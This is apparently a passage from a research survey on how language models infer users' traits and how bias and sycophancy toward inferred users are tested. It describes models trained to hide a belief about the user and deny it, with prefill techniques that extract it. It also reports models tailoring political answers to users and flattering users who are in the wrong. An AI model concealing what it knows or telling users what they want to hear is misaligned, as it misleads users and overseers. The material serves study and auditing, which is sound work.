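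Steering along such a direction could change the model's estimate of where the user lives or which language they speak. A different answer might then be reasonable, for example to a question about local doctors. When Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of selected neurons, some biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained because the information was spread too widely for a few neurons to control it.

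### Asking the activations a question

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of the trait it detects, so it finds only traits the tester thought to look for. Choi and colleagues instead trained *decoders* that answer open-ended questions about the user. A decoder starts as a copy of the language model. It receives the original model's activations from a chat and a question such as "What is the user's marital status?", and learns to answer in words.

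For training, Choi and colleagues listed 80 kinds of trait, from marital status to how often someone exercises. They wrote descriptions that revealed a trait and paired them with requests whose answers should depend on it. For example, they paired a description of the user's exercise habits with a question about how many calories to eat per day. They kept an example only if the model's replies assumed the trait, and did so more than without the description. This left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for the 70B version.

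The researchers trained the decoders on 74 of the 80 kinds of trait and held back the other six, including gender, age group and religion, to test whether a decoder could handle questions about traits it hadn't trained on. The smaller model's decoder identified PRISM users' gender with 61% accuracy, only modestly better than asking the model directly (56%), which needs no special access. But the decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender did, and this agreement matters more than accuracy to someone trying to predict the model's answers.

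To steer the model's behaviour reliably, the researchers needed a decoder that used all the layers at once, not only a middle one.

A decoder can also give a convincing answer about an inference the original model never made, because it is itself a language model and may work out the trait from traces of the user's words in the activations. Comparing the decoder's answers with the original model's revealed beliefs guards against this, but on real chats Choi and colleagues could do so only for gender in the smaller model. For the other traits and the larger model, every follow-up question they tried pushed the model's answers heavily towards one group.

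Others have since made this approach more general. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The system first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, which a person can inspect as well as the final answer. Anthropic's *activation oracles* also answer questions about activations. Researchers have used them to extract the secret word from a model trained to give hints without saying it.

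### Tracing a guess back to its source

*Circuit tracing* works backwards from a word the model produced to the parts of the network that contributed to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B a score:

score = the neuron's activation × how much the output would change per unit of activation

They calculated the second factor on a simplified version of the network that behaves the same way on that input. Then they kept only the neurons with high scores.

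In the researchers' main example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons in the trace, including some for Texas and some for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states, which suggests it had identified the state first and then the capital.

The researchers applied the same method to the model's picture of the user. In one prompt, the user says they lift heavy weights at the gym and asks for a Wikipedia-style fact box about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the answer, up to "gender =", and the model continued with "Male". Tracing back from that word, they found neurons whose contributions differed between users the model labelled male, female and non-binary. One neuron perfectly separated the male cases from the rest, and its automatically generated description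 referred to gender markers.

Arora and colleagues call the data "relatively contrived" because it forces the model to state a gender. Some of the neurons may serve more to fill in a gender field than to represent a belief about the user. A chatbot recommending a running shoe never has to produce the word "Male", so researchers would have no such word to trace back from.

They also found that the model doesn't store its inferences about the user at a fixed token position, so a probe that reads only the last token could miss them. The added sentence in Chen and colleagues' method may help by leading the model to represent the trait at the last token, but then the tester is again prompting for the inference.

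A full trace can contain too many neurons for a person to interpret. *ADAG* (2026), from the same team, automates the interpretation by grouping related neurons and describing each group in ordinary language. A tester still needs to change a group's activations to find out whether the description matches what the group does.

### Recovering a trait that a model denies knowing

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model has inferred about its user, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training versions of Gemma 2 9B to reply as if the user were always a woman, or always a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Because the models learned this in training rather than from the user's messages, the experiment tests methods for finding a belief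 but not the model's ability to infer one.

A smaller model, acting as auditor, then guessed the user's gender. In some trials it saw only the user's message and the reply. In others it also got information from inside the audited model, such as the words a middle layer would predict if the model produced its next word from that layer. This information generally improved the guesses. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original Gemma, which had no secret, and it didn't help.

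A method that doesn't require access to the model's internals worked even better. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may avoid the secrecy it learned as an assistant. These methods let the auditor identify the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

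The internal methods were weaker when someone asked the model directly for its secret. The model could refuse without using the secret, so its activations often contained little trace of it. A tester looking for a hidden trait should therefore also take readings while the model responds to an ordinary question whose answer depends on that trait, such as what to wear to a wedding.

The training data also affected how easy the secrets were to find. In an earlier draft of the study, Cywiński and colleagues hadn't mixed any unrelated chats into the training, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good at recovering a secret word from another of their models. Even in the improved version, each model learned its secret in one short round of training. A belief that emerges over months of normal training may be more spread out and harder to recover.

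### From small open models to large closed ones

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), though Choi and colleagues' largest had 70 billion. A bigger model may draw inferences that these can't, or represent them in a way that a linear probe doesn't capture. The agreement between small models in the emoji study is encouraging, but the same pattern may not hold in the strongest current systems.

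Another weakness is that the training chats feature invented users, who express their traits more clearly than real people tend to. Probes have performed much worse on real chats. Anyone who wants to use a probe on a live service needs to test it on messages from that service, with labels the users supplied themselves.

Outsiders can't do any of this with Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the activations stay on the developer's computers. Cywiński and colleagues note that even external auditors who test models before release generally see only inputs and outputs. Where a developer allows it, outsiders can write the start of an answer and let the model continue. They could also ask the developer to run probes on an agreed set of chats. The developer would then need to disclose how it trained the probes, which layers and token positions they read, and how they score a neutral message. Without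 the score for a neutral message, readers couldn't tell whether a report that the model took 90% of users for men reflected only the probe's default.

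## Setting up a fair comparison between users

A tester without access to a model's internals can still send it the same question from different users and compare the answers. This works on any chatbot and measures what users receive. But the tester first has to decide which differences would be faults and then how to indicate who is asking, and either choice can change the result.

### Would the right answer change?

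The usual criterion is whether the right answer to the same request would change if only the user's trait changed. If it wouldn't, any systematic difference between the model's answers is a fault.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses questions whose answers should not depend on whether the user is Black or White, or a man or a woman. One user has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. Another has a job offer from a large technology company in Seattle, lists their degree, experience and duties, and asks what salary to request. A third works over 40 hours a week in New Hampshire without overtime pay and asks whether the employer is breaking the law.

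Giving every user the same answer can also be a mistake. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) note that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are heart attack symptoms for many women. A chatbot that reassured everyone would fail some women. Before the test begins, an expert therefore needs to check which answers should stay the same across users, as doctors did for the medical questions in that study.

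People disagree more when a trait is evidence of something relevant. Weeber and colleagues found that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users who stated their age, perhaps because the models inferred that they had more experience. If the message describes the user's experience, age should not change the recommendation, and the higher figure is a fault. If it doesn't, age is some evidence of experience, and the tester has to decide whether the chatbot may use that evidence or should ask the user.

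### Useful service or stereotype?

The criterion is of limited use for recommendations, which often have no single right answer. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods by sending about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models, all of which now have successors. Some of the imagined users stated their race, while others only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. For each recommended place, the researchers looked up the share of people there who were of the user's race.

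Stating a race other than White raised that share a lot. Mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a race raised it less, though consistently, and dialect made little difference. Kantharuban and colleagues then had the users ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. The models nearly always answered yes to users who had stated that they were Black or Hispanic, but at most 7.7% of the time to users who had only hinted at their race. When the models answered no, the answer wasn't reliable. GPT-4o's recommended neighbourhoods were 12.5% Black on average when the request contained no cue, and 15.9% Black when a Black user's request contained one but the model answered no.

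The argument for tailoring is that an untailored answer may already suit one group. With no cue, GPT-4o recommended universities where 77.6% of students were White on average, and cues that the user was White raised this only to 79.0%. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that White users get recommendations suited to their group without revealing anything, while other users must disclose more to get the same service. A Black student who says "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black colleges, and a chatbot that ignored the remark would be unhelpful.

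The argument against tailoring answers to a user's inferred race is that the model may guess the race wrong, or guess it correctly and still misjudge what the user wants, since people of any race can enjoy Japanese films. American cities also have a history of confining minority residents to particular areas, so steering people to neighborhoods by race can do harm even when the guess is correct. Some of the models' explanations were stereotypes. When users differed only in dialect and had the same transport needs, the models emphasized buses and subways to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users.

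The study's measure can't show which of these arguments is right. It counts a neighbourhood with more Black residents as a closer match for a Black user, but the two sides disagree about whether that user would prefer it.

One option is to count tailoring as proper only when the user requests it. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* to test eight models that accept speech, which can reveal a speaker's age and gender whatever the words are. They note that other tests have rewarded models for tailoring answers to a speaker's gender without a request, so the same behaviour can raise a model's score in one test and lower it in another. With this rule, testers don't have to decide what each group wants. But applied strictly, it would also penalise a chatbot for simplifying an explanation for an eight-year-old who hadn't asked.

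Users' own views give the rule some support. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 contributors to the PRISM dataset after two years to compare models blind. For acceptability, they rated methods that rely on what users deliberately tell a model at 74 out of 100, and methods that rely on inferences from sources such as chat history at 52.5. The share whose written preferences included personalised guidance had grown from 42% to 50%, but participants preferred the first reply of a model that had received a description of them 18% of the time, and that of the generic model 22% of the time. Much of that gap came from the personalised model's shorter replies, so it isn't good evidence that people dislike being described to a chatbot.

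### Better on average, wrong about the person

Tailoring can improve a model's average score and still treat people as if they were all typical of their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions, first with no information about the person and then with a profile of details such as age, education, occupation and continent. With the profile, the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own rose for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

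Zhong and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own answers with the typical answers of the person's demographic group. GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's in 81% of cases. If another member of the group had answered in the model's place, the figure would have been about 50%.

Some of this movement towards the group is sensible guessing. Suppose half of a group rate the importance of religion at 4 out of 10 and the other half at 8. A model that guesses 6 for everyone is always off by 2, which is better than a general default of 3, which is off by 3 on average, but 6 is still wrong for everyone in the group. A profile that contains only group-level facts can't support a much better guess, and the mistake is to treat that guess as knowledge of the individual. But better accuracy can't be the whole explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the profile lowered the correlation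 from 0.60 to 0.55, and the model still moved towards the group in 69% of cases.

Replacing the profile with a simulated chat history reduced GPT-5.1's figure from 81% to 32%. Zhong and colleagues see the chat history as a better way to preserve individuality. But although the model moved away from the stereotype, its answers did not get closer to the person's own. The correlation between them was 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the topic of the chat, which is lower than when the model had no information about the person.

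These findings suggest that testers should separate results for questions with a right answer from results for recommendations. When the right answer doesn't depend on the trait, a systematic difference in answers is a fault. For recommendations, the tester should record whether the user asked for the trait to be considered, and report unrequested tailoring separately. The tester can then judge the tailoring by whether a fully informed user would endorse it, a rule of thumb from Choi and colleagues.

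### Four ways to tell the model who is asking

The second choice is how to convey the trait. Tonneau and colleagues compared four kinds of cue to a user's race:

- **Stated identity.** A note placed before the request, as if from the chatbot's memory, describes the user as, for example, a Black male.
- **First name.** The note gives only a name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender.
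- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated the request into African American Vernacular English. A native speaker checked all 546 phrases that made up the prompts and corrected two.
- **Conversation history.** A real chat by a Black or White American comes before the request. The chats came from PRISM and one other dataset.

The last column of the table shows how often GPT-5.2 answered "Black" when Tonneau and colleagues gave it prompts with a Black cue and asked it to guess the user's race.

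| Cue | Where it occurs in real use | What else it can change | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | Rarely, unless it bears on the request | May look like a request for tailoring | 99% |
| First name | Wherever the account or memory supplies it | Apparent class, age, religion and origin | 9–36% |
| Dialect | In the messages of some users | Formality, region and the wording of the request | 10% |
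| Conversation history | In every chat after the first message | Length, tone and topic | 0.2% |

The more realistic a cue is, the more it tends to change besides the trait being tested. A stated identity changes little else, but few people state their race before asking about overtime pay. Names are more natural, but they can also suggest religion or national origin. One of the three lists gives Yitzchok and Pasquale as White men's names and Mamadou as a Black man's, so a difference in answers might not be due to race. Names are also useless for some traits. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImplicitBBQ* that no name reliably signals wealth or age, and that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French.

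Signaling a user's race through dialect changes the wording of the question, and many Black Americans don't write to chatbots in dialect. A conversation history is what a deployed model actually receives, but including one made the average prompt four to seven times as long, and the topic of the earlier chat can affect the advice regardless of who the user is.

Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that stating an identity and writing in a dialect could have opposite effects on a model's refusals.

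### One model, opposite verdicts

If the four cues were interchangeable, they would all lead to the same conclusion about how models treat Black and White users. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts on health, salaries and law, sent to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or a dollar figure, which makes the answers easy to compare but misses differences in tone or detail.

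For each request, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated these shifts across thousands of requests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same requests in the same proportions.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
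| Different sets of past chats, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity, same race | 0.84 |
| Past chats and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.49 |
| All different kinds of cue, same race | 0.66 |
| Same kind of cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |

Most strikingly, the last two rows show that the models reacted more similarly to a Black and a White user whose race was signalled in the same way than to two Black users whose race was signalled in different ways. This is probably partly because every name appears in the same kind of note, and the note may change an answer whatever name is in it.

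The models could have treated the two groups unequally despite the 0.98 correlation. If a model gave every Black user a salary figure $1,000 below the White user's, the shifts would still correlate perfectly. To find such gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, so that 1 means parity. On health, GPT-5.2's ratio ranged from 0.993 to 1.077 across cues. Depending on the cue, a tester could conclude that the model told Black users to see a doctor slightly less often than White users or nearly 8% more often.

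The three models and three subjects make nine pairs. For race, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions in eight of the pairs, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. Tonneau and colleagues then counted how often a single cue differed from the majority result in its pair. This happened in 32% of cases for race (23 of 71) and 23% for gender. For race, dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine pairs, and conversation history did so in five.

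With so many prompts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Llama's ratios on legal questions ran from 0.950 to 1.000, which counts as a reversal because the highest ratio was slightly above 1 before rounding. The 32% also includes cases where a cue showed no gap but the majority showed one, so not all of it reflects gaps in opposite directions.

The majority isn't a neutral standard, because three of the seven or eight cues in each pair were lists of names, which behaved almost identically and so tended to fall on the same side. This may be part of why names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect and real chats often did. Using a weighted average instead of the majority gave the same 32%, but names supplied much of that data too. The study shows convincingly that one cue can't establish the direction of a small gap, but it gives less reason to think that a large gap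 would reverse.

### Did the model notice the cue?

A model can look fair because it never detected the trait. Ambilduke and colleagues found this in Voxtral, one of the speech models they tested. It heard a speaker and chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. For elderly speakers, it chose the stereotype 49% of the time, close to an even split. But when asked to classify speakers by age, it correctly identified only 13% of the elderly ones. When the prompt stated the speaker's age, it chose the stereotype 76% of the time.

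Failure to identify a speaker's traits from their voice doesn't explain every such result. Qwen3-Omni recognised 88% of elderly speakers but chose the stereotype only 53% of the time, compared with 85% when the prompt stated their age. It could work out the age when asked but made little use of it otherwise. Stating labels made the models more stereotyped, but also more useful, because it helped them tailor answers when users requested it.

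Tonneau and colleagues checked whether the models noticed the cues by having each one guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 almost always identified the user's race when it was stated, but it inferred "Black" from only about 10% of the dialect prompts and almost none of the chat histories. Llama's results were similar, but it did worse with names. OLMo2 recognised 65% of stated Black identities and never guessed "Black" from the other cues.

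Earlier tests have shown that what a model guesses about a user when asked doesn't always match what it infers in ordinary use. Its answers can also change without any such guess. OLMo2 never labelled a dialect prompt as Black, yet it suggested salaries about 8% lower for dialect than for standard English. It may have reacted to the wording alone. If so, users who write in dialect would still get worse advice, but a remedy that targets the model's beliefs about race might not help them.

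To separate these influences, Tonneau and colleagues fitted a regression for each model and subject:

answer = request + a × guessed race + b × cued race + c × reading level

The first term accounts for whatever is particular to each request. Reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a school grade estimated from word and sentence length. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the model's guess that a user was Black rather than White was associated with a figure $1,239 higher. The race the cue was meant to signal accounted for only $238, and each extra grade of reading level was associated with a figure $254 lower. One set of chat histories raised the reading level by about five grades, which corresponds to a figure nearly $1,300 lower, a difference about as large as the one associated with guessed race.

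Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine pairs of model and subject, and guessed race in seven of them. Where guessed race mattered, it generally mattered more than the race the researchers had tried to signal. This suggests that a test sorting users only by the intended trait can miss what the model responded to.

But a regression of this kind doesn't show that the guess caused the answer, since some other feature of the prompt could have influenced both. When the researchers controlled for length, tone and other features, the estimate for GPT-5.2's salary advice remained large but wasn't statistically significant, and the estimate for Llama's legal advice fell almost to zero. Reading level is also a crude summary of the differences between a long, friendly chat and a one-line memory note.

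### The same problem in seven other models

Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tests. They compared six cues in seven models (GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The users differed in age, gender or race. The questions covered health, salaries, law, disputes from a Reddit forum, medical misinformation and requests for help with political writing. They collected about 10.5 million responses.

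They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name, in the developer's instructions | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's own message | 20 of 24 |

A tester could find the same models almost entirely fair or biased nearly everywhere, depending on how the test conveys the user's identity. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a signal to use it in their answers. That would make sense if people usually mention a trait because it matters to their question. Tests that state the user's identity may therefore overestimate how much ordinary users' traits affect the answers they get.

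Names aren't a safe substitute for real chat histories either. Real histories produced a difference between groups in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. In 12 of the other 15 combinations, where real histories produced no difference, at least one other cue did. On the Reddit disputes and the political writing, stating a user's race tended to reverse the pattern between Black and White users that appeared with real histories.

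Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers given under different cues and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts that the cues caused and found 0.66. These results are compatible. A senior engineer gets a higher salary figure than a junior one under any cue, so the answers correlate strongly even if the cues move them differently. The shifts are more informative for studying the effect of a cue.

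The two studies aren't fully independent, since both drew questions from the same collection and chats from PRISM. Both also relied on a small number of real conversations, which is easy to miss given how many responses they collected. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations for each group and didn't control their topics. If two of the five Black users happened to discuss illness, the model's medical advice might change for that reason. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 conversations from each source for every combination of race and gender, which is better, but a million prompts built from those 200 chats still reflect at most 200 people.

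### A procedure for comparing users

1. **Define the faults first.** Pick questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the trait and have an expert confirm it. Decide how large a gap would matter, because a big enough test will find trivial ones.
2. **Use several kinds of cue.** Include at least one that real users of the service produce. Within each kind, use many names, phrasings or conversations, so that no single example decides the result.
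3. **Check what each cue carries.** Have the model guess the trait in a separate chat. Compare the cues' length, reading level, tone and topic, and have people say what each one suggests to them. Vedula and colleagues did this for cues such as "has wrinkles". Only 60 of their 140 candidates passed, and none of the cues for race did.
4. **Add an unmarked control and an irrelevant cue.** The unmarked version contains no cue at all. The irrelevant one has the same format as the real cues but suggests nothing about the trait.
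5. **Repeat the prompts.** Models vary from run to run. When Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on a sample of prompts, this variation was 5 to 18 times smaller than the spread between cues, so chance didn't explain their results.
6. **Report each cue separately.** Give the size and direction of the gap for every cue, and the range across them. A single average could hide two real effects that cancel out.

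The two controls in the fourth step serve different purposes. Suppose a model suggests a salary of $90,000 with no cue, $92,000 when a memory note says the user owns a blue pen, $92,000 when the note gives a White man's name and $92,100 when it gives a Black man's. A tester who compared only the Black name with the unmarked request would report a $2,100 advantage for Black users, but adding a note accounts for $2,000 of that, and the gap between the names is $100. Vedula and colleagues used irrelevant details, including a blue pen, as controls in their study of stereotypes about people described in a question. Open-weight models rarely drew unwarranted conclusions from the irrelevant details but often did from the meaningful ones, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause.

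An unmarked request isn't neutral, because some models still infer the user's race from it. Llama and OLMo2 labeled the users behind nearly all unmarked requests "White", while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". This makes dialect especially hard to test. Tonneau and colleagues compared African American Vernacular English with unmarked standard English, because a dialect associated with White speakers would also have signaled region or class. Adding a version in casual standard English would help show how much of the difference comes from informality.

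If the cues still give different results after these checks, the tester shouldn't pick the most convenient cue or report a general effect of race. The model is reacting to particular names, phrasings and conversations, so its overall effect on a group depends on how often members of that group use them. For a deployed chatbot, the tester should weight the results by how common each cue is in the chatbot's own traffic. A large gap that appears only when people state their race may affect few users, while a small gap triggered by dialect could affect some users in every chat they have.

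## Testing whether answers bend to the user's views

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether the minimum wage should go up. One has mentioned a deer hunt and a church supper, the other a climate march. If the chatbot talks mainly about lost jobs to the first and mainly about poverty to the second, it may have guessed each person's politics and answered to match, a behavior called tailored sycophancy.

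Agreeing with a stated opinion differs from tailored sycophancy because the model doesn't have to infer anything about the user. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* describes a 2026 benchmark of 4,950 prompts in which users give an opinion and ask the model to agree. A model can fail that test by giving in to everybody. To find tailored sycophancy, the tester looks for a change in the model's position, the facts it asserts or the arguments it leaves out. A warmer tone doesn't count if the position and facts stay the same, and neither does choosing relevant examples. A farmer and a nurse can get the same account of income tax, one illustrated with a tractor and the other with night shifts.

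### Measuring the movement

The tester asks each question with no information about the user, asks it again with a cue to the user's politics, and places both answers on a left-right scale. Then:

net shift = share of answers that move towards the user's presumed side − share that move away

Suppose there are 200 questions and the cue suggests that the user is conservative. Fifty answers move right, 20 move left and 130 don't move, so the net shift is 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points to the right. When the tester repeats the original prompts unchanged, 40 answers still move, 18 right and 22 left, for a net shift of −2 points. Counting changed answers would therefore overstate the cue's effect, because 35% change with the cue but 20% change without it. The 15-point shift is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error would be √70 / 200, or about 4 points, if the 70 answers had moved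 in random directions.

The test needs users with views on both sides, because a model whose answers are already near one end of the scale can't move much further in that direction. It also needs balanced questions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the popular Political Compass Test, so a model that tended to agree with any statement would look right-wing on it.

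### The first biographies

Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in 2022. They put a short user biography before political questions and found that models tended to choose the answer that matched the described person's likely views. This tendency was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 52 billion parameters.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, repeated the political test and two similar ones on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate of answers matching the user's views by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion raised it by another 10%. When they removed the user's views from the prompts, the models no longer favoured those answers, so the match didn't come from the models' own leanings. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may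 be better at working out which answer fits the user. If so, a small model could score well on these tests because it can't tell which answer fits.

The pattern wasn't universal. In a later rerun of one of the non-political tests, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time, whatever their size, though some of its post-trained models were clearly sycophantic.

The political biographies also stated the user's politics, so the model didn't have to infer that a user was conservative. It still had to know which answer a conservative would prefer.

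### Why training on approval could teach it

In one common form of post-training, people compare two replies and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate preference model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 comparisons between pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage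 points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

This is better evidence about sycophancy in general than about sycophancy tailored to the user. Sharma and colleagues labeled matches with the user's stated beliefs separately from matches with beliefs the user only implied, but their regression couldn't reliably separate the two effects, so they reported a combined effect.

They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. It rated a persuasive reply that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Training on approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy, because the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and selecting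 replies with the preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

OpenAI had a public failure of this sort in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its testers had been told to focus on tone and style, but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy.

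### ChatGPT with a political memory

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would generalise from a few opinions to a whole political outlook. They gave it views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions on other topics, such as what the three biggest problems in the world are.

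The researchers gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) the views either by typing them into its custom instructions, which apply to every chat, or by getting its memory feature to store them. Repeating the statements up to ten times stored nothing, so they had to discuss the views with the chatbot. It kept responding with arguments against the Republican persona's views on diversity programmes and vaccination, and saved them only when told to "remember" them. The two memory accounts therefore had quite different histories, which might have affected the later answers.

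To compare answers, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of different words found in both answers / number found in either

On average, the Republican and Democratic answers scored 0.24 against each other, whether ChatGPT had received the views through memory or custom instructions. By this measure, the Republican persona's two sets of answers, one from each method, differed from each other about as much, at 0.23. The two Democratic sets were more alike, at 0.30. The study has no general baseline from repeated prompts, since the researchers asked most questions only once per condition. They did ask for news stories and scientific developments on two different days, and the news lists mostly changed even for the same persona.

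Word overlap is also a poor measure of how far an answer's political position has shifted. "Raise taxes now" and "never raise taxes now" score 0.75, while "cut taxes" and "lower levies" score zero.

The content of the answers reveals more. When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican persona with custom instructions to secure the border. When asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and enforcing immigration laws. It suggested climate action and universal education to the Democratic persona. None of the four opinions concerned immigration or religion, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred those views from a stereotype. But its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

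These are single answers, and ChatGPT may have tailored them because the researchers entered the views in its custom instructions, in the box for what else it should know about the user. The design is still worth copying with more repeats, because the test questions don't overlap with the opinions the user gave.

### What two weeks of conversation add

Real users reveal who they are gradually. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's conversations, a memory profile distilled from them, or no context.

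They first measured *agreement sycophancy*, meaning overly affirming replies. The models responded to ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or imply that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

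| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Much of this increase probably isn't tailored to the student. Synthetic chats that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain and colleagues also checked whether it mattered how well a model understood a student's personality, and found no significant difference in the two models they examined. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain some of their larger effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and likewise reports that such systems may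 increase sycophancy.

Jain and colleagues also measured *perspective sycophancy*, meaning answers that reflect the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies the US government could adopt, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could guess the student's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT when the model guessed very accurately than when it inferred nothing.

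Tailored sycophancy would produce this pattern, but the effect is modest and the study can't establish the cause. Students whose politics are easy to guess may also have talked about different things. The students rated the answers with and without context differently in 48% of pairs, but they never rated two context-free answers to the same question. Each answer described one policy out of many, so some of those differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

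### Newer models, mostly told the user's politics

Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most divisive questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time by default. This fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the user was instead described as a progressive Democrat. In extra runs, random variation was far smaller than the shift caused by the conservative prompt.

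The models also inferred a user in the default condition, which gave no cue about who was asking. When they had to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time with no cue, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. They nearly always described the unknown asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models usually test as left-leaning partly because they accommodate this imagined auditor. If that is right, a request with no cue isn't politically neutral either, although the question about what the asker wants to hear may itself have prompted the models to guess who was asking.

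The models might also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this by pointing out that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right. That is weak evidence, because they measured movement from the default, and a model that started further left had further to move to answer like a conservative.

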